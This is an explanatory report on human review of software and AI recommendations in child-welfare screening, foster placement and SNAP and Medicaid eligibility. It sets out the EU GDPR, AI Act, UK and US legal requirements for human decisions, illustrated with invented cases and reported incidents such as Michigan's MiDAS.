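# Human review of AI recommendations in child welfare, benefits and service intake

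## Recommendations, decisions and the people between them

Public agencies use software, some of it AI and much of it simpler, to help decide what happens to people who need protection or support. Child-welfare offices use it to score reports of abuse and search for foster homes, benefit offices to check claims, and intake desks to route people to services. Officially, a member of staff usually reviews the software's output and then makes the decision.

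A *recommendation* is any machine output meant to influence a decision about a person, whether a score, a flag, a match, a route, a draft or a summary. A *decision* is the act that changes what the person receives or what the agency does to them. An *adverse decision* denies, cuts, ends or recovers a benefit, or imposes an investigation or a placement. *Human review* means that a person with the power to change the outcome examines a recommendation before it takes effect, which excludes officials who can see the recommendation but cannot change the result.

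### Three cases from input to outcome

In an invented example, a teacher phones a county child-abuse hotline about Maya, a seven-year-old who has come to school hungry all week. A call screener writes up the allegation and looks for the family in the county's files. Software then estimates how likely Maya is to enter foster care within two years, giving a score of 16 on a scale of 1 to 20. In this county, the software uses only the family's earlier records, so the teacher's report does not affect the score. The screener and a supervisor can see the score, but the teacher and the family cannot. The supervisor decides whether to send an investigator. Sending one is already an adverse decision, even if the visit turns up nothing.

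Daniel, who is ten and also invented, cannot stay with his mother tonight. In most US counties, according to *Matching Design with Algorithms and Applications to Foster Care* (2024), caseworkers choose homes one after another, each taking the best home still free for the child they represent, in whatever order they happen to start. Daniel's county has software that ranks licensed homes by the predicted chance of a stable placement, meaning one that lasts until the child goes home, the foster parents adopt, or the child ages out of care. His caseworker sees the top five, phones two of them, and picks one; a supervisor signs. Nobody sees the sixth home. Nor does anyone see Daniel's aunt two streets away, who has no licence and so is not in the database. (Matching a child to a household differs from recommending a kind of setting, such as a family home or a restrictive treatment facility. *A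 Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020) treats these as separate types of tool.)

Rosa works irregular hours in a warehouse and applies for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. Character-recognition software reads her pay stubs. A checking tool compares the figures with wage records and flags a gap of $310 a month, which came from one week of overtime. An eligibility specialist sees the flag next to the application and can approve the claim, ask for proof or deny it. Rosa sees only a letter asking for more documents.

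Rosa is a made-up example, but Michigan's process is roughly similar. States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) describes a document reader at the start, an AI "case reader" that checks cases before benefits are paid, and eligibility staff who are responsible for every decision.

A recommendation can become a decision here. If Rosa's payment waits three weeks while the letter goes back and forth, the flag has changed what she receives before any specialist has ruled on her claim. The hold is itself a decision, and somebody should be responsible for it. In a similar case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision, as Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*.

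### Rules, risk models and language models

The reviewer's job depends heavily on what kind of tool produced the recommendation. A fixed rule applies conditions that people wrote, and it stays the same until people change it. Examples include matching a claim against wage records and adding up "points" to set a level of benefit. *Rethinking the Loop*, a guide from two advocacy groups (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), lists the usual failures: programmers mistranslate the policy into code, the input data are wrong in ways a clerk might have spotted, and staff lose the chance to use judgement where the rule does not fit. A mistake in the rule also affects every case the rule is applied to.

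Michigan's unemployment-fraud system, MiDAS, which dates from 2013, shows how small such a mistake can look. According to States Newsroom, it treated any discrepancy as fraud and averaged a person's whole income instead of looking at individual paychecks. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first half of a thirteen-week quarter and then lost the job, averaging would give $500 for every week of the quarter, including those in which the worker truthfully reported no pay.

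A statistical risk model uses past cases to estimate how likely an outcome is. Maya's score of 16 comes from such a model. If 30 of every 100 children with that score later enter care, 70 do not, and the score can't show which group Maya is in. So a reviewer can rarely show that a single score is wrong, and can only add facts about the child that the model lacked. A whole model can also be wrong. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points to biased training data, models that fit old data closely but do badly on new cases, rare situations with few precedents, and proxies. The model in Maya's county predicts entry into foster care, an action the agency takes, as a proxy for harm to the child, which nobody records directly.

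Language models produce text, such as answers, case file summaries and draft letters. Code for America's *Our Anthropic partnership* describes a tool built on the Claude model that answers SNAP caseworkers' policy questions. The characteristic errors of language models are fluent but false statements and summaries that omit something important. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that general-purpose models are much harder to review than narrow tools. With a narrow tool, a person adds context and judgement to a limited technical result. A general-purpose model automates the analysis itself, so to find an error the reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out independently. This argument is convincing for a summary of a 200-page file, but it is probably too strong for a tool that quotes the policy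 passage it relied on, since a caseworker can look up the quoted rule in a minute.

Real products mix these types. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan's case reader, MiCARA, combines AI with rules-based indicators. The software Nevada bought gives potential errors a risk score so that workers can start with the most likely ones. A specialist looking at a flag may need to know which part of the product raised it.

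### Who acts, and when

A *human in the loop* is an arrangement in which no decision takes effect until a person has acted on the case. Baum and Laux call this person a gate. They contrast it with a human *on* the loop, a switch, who can step in to stop or change decisions that the system produces by default. The two differ in what happens if the person does nothing. If Maya's report sits in a queue until the supervisor acts, the supervisor is a gate. If the county changed its settings so that any score above 18 opened an investigation unless a supervisor objected within the hour, the same supervisor would be a switch.

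In some systems, a person reviews a decision only after it has taken effect, and only if the person affected appeals. Michele Gilman, a law professor interviewed by States Newsroom, said that MiDAS claimants could get human review only by appealing to an administrative law judge. She considers even that review meaningless because nobody could explain the system's determinations. Waiting for an appeal is also slow. *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes the case of Marie Noon, a Michigan woman who was eligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, but missed out in 2025 because of an error in the state's benefits system and spent months contesting it.

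A periodic audit of last month's logs can lead to changes in next month's settings, but it does nothing for the person the agency has already refused. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this aggregate supervision "over the loop" and observes that it detects individual harm late. According to the book, approval of each case is the strongest control but becomes rubber-stamping when volume is high, and monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades. The book recommends combining these controls according to the stakes, with case-by-case approval for large sums or vulnerable people.

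Human review does not by itself ensure sound decisions. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found that 93 percent of MiDAS's fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44 percent of the findings in cases a person had reviewed. The gap may partly reflect which cases went to a reviewer, so it is a poor measure of what review achieved, but 44 percent is a dreadful error rate regardless. Baum and Laux point out that someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but oversees nothing. *Meaningful review* requires a reviewer who has the competence, information, time and authority to reach a different result, and who uses them. An *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation.

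### How reviewers go wrong

*Automation bias* means following machine advice, or missing what the machine fails to flag, despite evidence that the machine is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats these as two classes of error. The specialist makes the first error by denying Rosa's claim because of the flag, although the file contains a pay stub showing one week of overtime. The specialist makes the second by approving another family's claim at too low an amount because the screen showed no warning, leaving a childcare receipt on page four unread. A missing flag is easy to forget, but it is in effect a recommendation to go ahead, and an agency that reviews only flagged cases never examines it.

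*Under-reliance*, the opposite, is rejecting or ignoring machine advice that is right. A screener who has seen two absurd scores might stop looking at scores and miss a high one based on three earlier reports about the same child. *Selective adherence* is following the advice mainly when it matches what the reviewer already believed. For example, a supervisor who doubts that young single fathers can cope might send high scores for their children straight to an investigator, but explain away equally high scores for the children of married couples.

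*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* links time pressure and complex tasks to over-reliance on AI recommendations. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that a lighter mental load and a sense of accountability reduce it.

Two rates measure these failures separately. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, and the *false override rate* is the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly change. Suppose a tool raises 200 flags, of which 40 are wrong. One office overrides 26 flags, 10 of them wrong and 16 right, which gives a catch rate of 25 percent and a false override rate of 10 percent. Another office also overrides 26, all of them wrong, which gives a catch rate of 65 percent and a false override rate of zero. Both offices agree with the tool 87 percent of the time, so an agency that tracks only agreement cannot tell them apart.

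### What the review is for

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who put a person in the loop rarely say what the person is there to do. They list nine possible roles, including preserving jobs and standing in as proof that something was done. They suspect many humans in the loop today play this stand-in role.

Four purposes of human review matter most for these agencies. Review can catch errors, like the misread overtime. It can also add context when a recommendation is correct on the data but still wrong for the person. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a medical risk calculator that assumes blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Review can also make someone answerable for the result. Finally, it can show respect to the person affected, who gets a hearing and reasons from another human being instead of being treated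 as a data record.

A review design can serve one of these purposes and fail another. An auditor who rereads flagged files overnight and never speaks to claimants may catch many typing errors, but will not learn that Rosa's overtime was a one-off or give her a hearing. A kind caseworker can listen to a family and explain the score, but cannot correct a mistake without the power to depart from it.

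Accountability is the easiest purpose for agencies to fake. A supervisor who signs sixty decisions an hour can be blamed when one goes wrong, despite having had no real chance to prevent it. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person in this position. They also cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. A human signature may therefore make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the signer gave accurate reasons for it.

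### Why use is growing in 2026

Route Fifty's *AI could help clear food stamp backlogs plaguing some states* (2024) reported that states short of workers were already turning to automation when the US Department of Agriculture wrote to 44 governors in February 2024 to warn that their states were slipping on key measures of food-stamp administration. The food-bank network Feeding America (2026) still links payment errors to staff shortages and outdated technology. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that SNAP and Medicaid will introduce stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks next year, which will add to the workload.

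The federal government has always paid for SNAP benefits in full. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the US tax and spending law, states that make too many payment errors will have to pay a share from fiscal 2028. According to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026), a state will pay 5 percent of benefits if its error rate is at least 6 percent, 10 percent if the rate is at least 8 percent, and 15 percent if it is at least 10 percent, with a temporary delay for the states with the highest rates. Based on the 2025 figures, 35 states may have to pay. The law also cuts the federal share of administrative costs from 50 to 25 percent, so states have less money for the staff who would do the checking.

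The way SNAP counts payment errors shapes which tools agencies buy. CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* splits the national error rate for fiscal 2025, 10.62 percent, into 9.28 percent overpayments and 1.33 percent underpayments. The rate does not count eligible families who are wrongly turned away. A state can therefore lower its rate with a tool that flags overpayments and a review process that approves the flags with little scrutiny. The American Civil Liberties Union raised this concern about Michigan's tool, citing incentives to deny benefits in error, in Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

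*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that careful oversight also takes up the time and expertise that automation was supposed to free. Blake reports that MiCARA ran 17,500 checks in three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, an average of less than nine dollars per check. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags correct cases, so outsiders cannot work out how much time its specialists spend clearing false alarms.

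## When European Union and United Kingdom law requires a human decision

Whether the law requires a human decision depends on how the agency reaches its decision and, in the European Union, also on what the software is for. Neither EU nor United Kingdom law has a general rule that a person must decide every benefit claim or report about a child. The two main EU laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, restricts some decisions that no person really makes. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI tools according to their use, but most of its duties for high-risk tools start only in December 2027. The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, rewrote the relevant part in 2025, and has no equivalent of the AI Act.

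### Article 22 of the GDPR

An agency should start with Article 22, because it already applies and covers simple fixed rules as well as AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

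Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect, and cutting or reclaiming a benefit must be one too. Child protection is less clear. An investigator's visit to Maya's home doesn't change anyone's legal status, but an investigation for neglect affects a family at least as seriously as the automatic refusal of an online credit application, which is the GDPR's example of a significant effect. Sending a caller to one of two equivalent clinics probably doesn't affect them significantly enough to count.

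Most disputes will be about the word "solely" in Article 22. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading, which would let an agency avoid the article by having a clerk click once on every case. Rijo notes that the article still applies when a reviewer rubber-stamps every score. The article does not define how much human involvement is enough, but the definition of meaningful review in the previous section is a sensible working test.

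The CJEU also reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an agency can break it even if nobody objects. Rijo reports that the European Commission has tried to change that reading, but Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* lists Article 22 as still in force in the EU with its original wording.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 825 million euros for automatically suspending drivers who had low ratings or were suspected of fraud. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. The authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber plans to appeal. A benefit office that stops payments because of a fraud flag is making much the same kind of decision.

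### Exceptions and the safeguards they carry

Article 22 allows a fully automated decision when it is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. In practice, a public agency will nearly always need a law authorising the decision, because a statutory benefit is not a contract and consent means little from someone who needs the money to pay rent.

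A law that authorises solely automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. When such a decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22 of the GDPR gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The article does not repeat this list for decisions authorised by law, but the CJEU held that the authorising law must provide at least the same rights. That law must also respect the GDPR's general principles, so passing a statute is not enough to make profiling lawful.

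A stricter rule covers health, ethnicity and other "special category" data. A fully automated decision may be based on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Disability claims nearly always involve health data, as do many child-protection files.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if a person really decides each case before the outcome is issued. Where a law has authorised an automated system, a reviewer who steps in afterwards at the claimant's request is a safeguard within that system. Article 22 effectively requires a human decision only where no exception applies. An agency that says "the GDPR requires human review" should be able to say whether it means a human decision in every case or a later review on request.

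The GDPR treats children as a special case, but less clearly than it should. According to Recital 71, part of its explanatory preamble, a fully automated measure of this kind "should not concern a child". Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding on their own, and Article 22 contains no such ban. Even so, an agency would struggle to defend a fully automated decision to investigate Maya's family.

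### When a score counts as the decision

One way round Article 22 is for one organisation to produce a score and another to act on it. SCHUFA, the German credit agency in *OQ v Land Hessen*, relied on this arrangement. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the decisions.

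The CJEU disagreed. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the CJEU held that the score played "a determining role" and that producing it was itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score worked. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court took the crucial fact, how strongly banks drew on the score, from the German court's description.

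A child-welfare office in an EU country that uses a triage score like Maya's has to find out how strongly its supervisors draw on the score, and their rate of agreement with it is not enough to show this. Suppose they send investigators in 97 of every 100 cases with a score above 15. If they would have sent investigators in 92 of the 100 without seeing the score, it changes few decisions. If they would have sent them in only 50, the score determines the outcome in nearly half the cases, and the supervisors' signatures may count for no more than the bank's did.

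The office should check high and low scores separately. Its supervisors might think hard about high scores but close every report that scores below 5 without reading it, which would significantly affect a child in danger.

The comparison with SCHUFA is imperfect because that case involved three parties, and the Court relied partly on the gap in protection between them. An office that builds and runs its own model has all the information itself, so a court might ask only whether the supervisor's involvement is real. If a vendor supplies the score, the facts are much closer to SCHUFA, and the vendor may also be making automated decisions, for which it would need a legal basis.

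### What the agency must explain

People subject to an Article 22 decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). Lawyers usually call the case Dun & Bradstreet Austria, after the company whose automated credit assessment led a mobile phone operator to refuse a customer a contract.

The customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data, according to a passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation must allow the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Sending the customer a formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed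 the result.

A letter telling a claimant like Rosa that "our system assessed your income" would clearly fail. A better letter would let her respond with a single document by explaining that the software compared her payslips with her employer's wage report, found a gap of 310 euros, treated one week of overtime as regular monthly income, and would not have raised a flag without that week.

Vendors often object that such details are trade secrets. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that the organisation must then give the material to a court or supervisory authority, which assesses the claim, rather than simply refuse to answer. After the ruling, Rijo reports, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply compliant information. A benefits or child welfare agency whose contract does not require the vendor to cooperate could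 easily miss such a deadline.

This right to an explanation applies mainly to decisions under Article 22. If an official really decides Rosa's claim, with the software's flag as one piece of evidence, the agency may not have to explain the flag to her. The AI Act partly fills this gap.

### Which tools the AI Act covers

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a person really makes the decision, but adding a human reviewer does not lower a tool's risk class under the AI Act, because that class depends on the tool's intended purpose. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* attributes this principle to the Commission's draft guidelines on classification. The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk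 AI systems* (2026).

The AI Act covers a tool only if it is an AI system, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people. A rule like the income averaging in Michigan's MiDAS could therefore do great harm without falling under the Act, although the GDPR would still apply to it.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. One entry covers AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This closely matches benefit checking, so a tool that scores Rosa's claim for likely overpayment probably counts as high-risk, even if its vendor markets it as "quality control".

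Child protection does not appear in the list by name. An agency has to argue from neighbouring entries:

- Hotline screening fits poorly under public services, because an investigation is not something for which a family is "eligible". A separate entry covers tools that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending emergency responders. It could include some urgent reports, but a teacher's call about a hungry child probably is not an emergency call in this sense.
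- A tool that decides which families qualify for home help or parenting support fits the public-services entry much better.
- Foster placement is a closer call. Care is plainly a public service, but software that ranks homes for Daniel works after the agency has already decided that he needs one. Whether choosing among homes amounts to evaluating his eligibility for a service is open to argument.
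- A tool that helps a family-court judge interpret the facts or apply the law would fall under the entry for the administration of justice. Police tools have an entry of their own.

Oddly, software that helps send investigators into a home may not be high-risk, even though software that reduces a housing allowance clearly is. Freshfields observes that the examples in the draft guidelines consistently treat AI as high-risk where it materially influences access to services or people's rights and freedoms, which supports a broad reading. But a system still has to fit a listed use to count as high-risk. A child-welfare agency would be safer treating screening and placement tools as high-risk. It should be doing most of what the duties require anyway, and the GDPR applies to both tools either way.

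Article 6(3) removes a listed tool from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, including by not materially influencing the outcome, and meets at least one of four conditions. The tool may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, do preparatory work for an assessment, or detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. Software that only turns scanned payslips into text might qualify.

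The exemption never covers profiling, as Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* also stresses. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A model that estimates whether Rosa is hiding income does this, and so does one that predicts whether Daniel's placement will last, though the exemption is relevant to the second model only if placement tools fall within Annex III. An agency therefore cannot claim the exemption by calling a risk score "preparatory".

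### The Act's rules on oversight, staff and explanation

Article 14 requires the people who build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it in a particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, especially when a system gives recommendations for people to act on. But a specialist who knows about automation bias can still approve Rosa's wrong flag.

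Article 14 of the EU AI Act also does not require a person to approve every benefit decision. Giving someone the ability to stop the system may be enough, if that suits the system's risks. Whether a person must decide each claim depends on the GDPR and the agency's national law.

Article 26 requires the agency using the tool, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention time, although support would be of little use without it. The agency must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

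Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an agency bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even after genuine human review, so it covers cases that the GDPR's right to an explanation may not cover.

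Most of this is not yet in force. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. This delays the duties for Annex III uses by sixteen months, but *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendment did not roll back anything already in force.

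A claimant might argue that the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies before the postponed rules do, because the article is outside Chapter III, the part of the Act that the postponement mainly concerns. An agency could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make tools already in service comply with the Act, so an agency with an older tool should check which deadline applies to it.

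### The United Kingdom's more permissive rule

The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

A UK agency can now fully automate many significant decisions without a special exception if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) lists the safeguards the agency must provide: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the outcome.

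A stricter rule still applies to fully automated decisions that rest even partly on sensitive data, known as special category data. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains that the agency must have the person's explicit consent, or the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. If the agency relies on contract or law, a substantial-public-interest condition must also apply. One health field in a housing claim could trigger this rule if the software uses it.

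Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's draft guidance turns the phrase into criteria. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision while it is still possible to change it;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks; and
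- take into account the data and factors behind the result.

The ICO wants a person to be involved in every decision, with a record of how they were involved. Spot checks are not enough, because an office that reviews 5 percent of its automated denials still has no human involvement in the other 95 percent. Designing the software or typing in the data does not count either. The version of Maya's office in which a high score opens an investigation unless a supervisor objects within the hour fails for the same reason, since nobody has been involved in the decision if the supervisor never opens the report.

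The draft is less helpful on fixed rules. The ICO says that software which merely applies a simple human rule may not be making a decision, and gives the example of a shop that accepts only certain payment cards. An agency might say the same of an income limit. That is plausible where the income figure is undisputed, but much less so for a rule that treats every mismatch as fraud, because calling a mismatch fraud is a judgement about the claimant. The ICO lists refusal of a benefit among decisions with legal effect, but its worked benefit example involves profiling, so it does not settle whether software that applies a fixed rule is making a decision. The ICO also lists a frozen bank account as a potentially significant decision, which suggests that an automatic hold on a benefit payment can be one too.

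None of this guidance is final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO says in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that the earlier version will stay available until it finalises the new one. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), which the ICO published on 13 November, still called the guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". A statutory code is to follow, and the ICO was still collecting evidence for it in October, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. Organisations need the help, because they apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, according to evidence cited in the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026).

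Huq points out that the UK safeguards also do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influences the outcome. People affected by these decisions must rely on appeals and general public law. The *Tameside* duty in the title of Huq's article, named after a 1970s court case, requires officials to take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need for a decision. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the wider legal landscape "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body coordinates AI regulation.

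### One benefit denial under both systems

Suppose Rosa lives in an EU country and applies for an income supplement. An AI tool flags her claim because it estimates that she probably has undeclared earnings, and an officer denies the claim. The officer handles ninety flagged claims a day, sees the estimate but not the payslips, and needs a manager's permission to overrule the estimate and approve a claim.

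The denial has a legal effect. The officer lacks the information and the authority to reach a different result, so the decision is solely automated in substance. Unless a national law authorises such denials and provides safeguards, the agency has broken Article 22, and would have done so even if Rosa did have undeclared earnings. If there is such a law, she can give her side, contest the result, ask how the tool used her data and demand that a person look at the case.

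Now suppose the agency gives the officer the payslips, enough time to read them and the power to approve the claim, and the officer still denies it after weighing the evidence. Article 22 then no longer applies to the decision, but from December 2027 the AI Act will, because the tool profiles people to help decide whether they get a public benefit. The agency will need trained overseers, and it will have to tell Rosa about the tool and explain its role if she asks.

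In the UK, the hurried officer's denial also counts as solely automated, but the agency needs no special authorisation if the tool uses only income data. It must tell Rosa about the decision and let her make representations, contest it and reach a human. If the tool also uses her record of a back injury, the stricter rule for health data applies. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make many social security decisions, which may provide the legal authority, but the agency must still meet a substantial-public-interest condition.

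The special UK safeguards do not apply when the careful officer makes the decision. Rosa gets a better decision and keeps her ordinary right of appeal, but she has no equivalent of Article 86 to help her find out how the estimate influenced the officer. If a UK agency wants her to be able to correct its mistakes, its denial letter should include the estimate and the payslip used to produce it.

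## When United States law requires a human decision

The United States has no federal statute like Article 22 of the GDPR that gives people a general right to have a person, rather than software, make decisions about them. An agency has to look for any requirement for a human decision in the law of the programme it runs, the constitutional guarantee of due process, federal policy on government use of AI, and the statutes of its own state.

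Federal departments issue guidance on how they read the law or would like agencies to act. Claimants usually cannot enforce this guidance, but it still matters in practice because the department that writes it often pays part of the state's costs.

### Who may certify a household for SNAP

SNAP has the clearest staffing rule. The Food and Nutrition Act and a federal regulation require states to use merit-system employees, meaning civil servants hired and kept on under competitive rules, to certify households. *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024), from the US Department of Agriculture's Food and Nutrition Service, which runs SNAP, lists the tasks that only these employees may do: interviewing applicants, determining eligibility, acting on changes that could affect benefits, and handling appeals and complaints about particular cases.

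Congress and the department wrote these limits with contractors in mind, not computers. Some states had given private firms parts of the certification process, and many people handled each case, often knowing too little about the programme. The federal government lost money and many applicants suffered. Contractors can still scan documents, run data matches and help a family get a missing pay stub. But if a contractor's wage match shows a gap in Rosa's income, the contractor can only note it, and a merit employee must decide what it means for her benefit. If a state ignores the rule, the Food and Nutrition Service can suspend or refuse its share of the state's administrative costs.

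The statute requires a civil servant to determine eligibility but does not mention software, which states have used to calculate benefits for decades. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo to all state agencies, tries to distinguish bots, which follow fixed rules and exercise no discretion, from AI, which makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. A state only has to notify the agency of a "major change" for a list of familiar uses, most of them bots and chatbots. It needs approval first for AI and for any other advanced automation not on the list.

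| Use | Where | What the state needs | What the merit employee does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing a periodic report that shows no change | Illinois, Kentucky, New Mexico | Notice | Handles reports that are incomplete or show a change |
| Preparing a recertification | Georgia | Notice | Reviews the case and recertifies the household |
| Taking a change of address or household members by phone or chat | Georgia | Notice | Reviews the flag and makes updates that need judgement |
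| Sending a notice of adverse action after a death match | Texas | Notice | Nothing described before the notice goes out |
| Flagging cases for review beyond standard processing, or using machine learning | Any state | Approval | Depends on the state's request, which must explain the effect on these employees' duties |

A periodic report is a form on which a household confirms its circumstances between full reviews. When nothing has changed, a bot can file it and the benefits continue. Georgia's recertification bot does more, filling in the information and flagging mismatches between the application and the existing record, but it does not certify anyone. The Georgia worker is therefore a gate in the sense used earlier, although the memo does not specify how closely the worker has to look at a case with no flags.

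The Texas bot is the exception. It compares state death records and Social Security data with the case file. If they match perfectly and the person reported dead is the only member of the household, it updates the case so that a notice of adverse action is sent. The memo does not mention anyone checking first. This is defensible, since a dead person does not need food benefits and the limit to one-person households keeps surviving relatives from losing theirs. The risk falls on a living person whom both databases record as dead, who has to open the letter and object in time. The federal agency lists this adverse step by a bot among the uses that need only notice, even though the programme has the firmest staffing rule.

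Rosa's flag belongs in the last row. The state could not avoid the approval process by calling the checking tool "rules-based", because the memo also covers tools that use plain logic to flag case records for extra review. In its request, the state must show how it will limit bias, how the tool will affect access to the programme, and how it will monitor accuracy over time. It must also explain how it could audit an individual action by the tool to support an appeal. The audit requirement matters most to Rosa, because without a record of what the tool did in her case, nobody at a hearing can tell her why it raised a flag.

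A state also needs a waiver to automate a policy outside the SNAP regulations. If the policy contradicts the Act itself, the state has to run a demonstration project, with a robust evaluation and no net cost to the federal government.

Both documents carry a notice that guidance does not have the force of law unless a statute expressly authorises it or a contract incorporates it. The merit-staff rule and the duty to report major changes are binding because they come from the Act and its regulations. The requirement to get approval for AI appears only in the memo, so a state could contest it, though few would want a dispute with the agency that reimburses them.

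### The 2026 invitation to test other staff

The staffing rule may be loosening. In March 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment rules, advised that states may choose their own staffing methods where no other law prescribes one. Another law does prescribe one for SNAP. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), a memo of 14 May, explains that officials are still working out how the advice fits with the Act. In the meantime, it invites states to propose demonstration projects in which non-merit staff carry out certification.

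The memo does not mention AI. Because "non-merit personnel" are still people, the invitation is hard to read as permission for software to certify anyone, and nothing in the memo withdraws the 2025 approval requirement. But a vendor could propose to supply both the tool that flags Rosa's claim and the contract worker who reviews the flag. The state would need approval for the tool under one memo and for the worker under the other. Neither memo specifies what such a reviewer must know, how much time the job needs, or whether the vendor may discipline a worker who rejects too many of its flags. A state that tries this should settle those points in its proposal.

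### Medicaid and unemployment insurance

Medicaid has a similar staffing rule. Federal law requires merit-based personnel standards, and a state Medicaid agency may delegate eligibility decisions only to a government agency with such standards, with an exception for the insurance marketplaces. But federal rules also require states to renew coverage from data they already hold, where they can, before sending out forms, and many states let their systems complete these renewals without a caseworker. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, told a hearing that county offices would be "completely overwhelmed" without the automated system that determines eligibility for Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid programme, according to ArcaMax.

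An automatic renewal rarely hurts the person it concerns, but a denial can, and federal rules name a human decision-maker for one kind of denial. When a private managed-care plan that covers Medicaid patients refuses a service, or approves less than the patient's doctor requested, an individual with appropriate expertise in the patient's needs must make that decision. This binding rule is about as close as federal benefits law comes to expressly requiring that a human make an adverse decision. It does not specify how long the expert must spend on the file, or whether the expert may see a software recommendation from the start.

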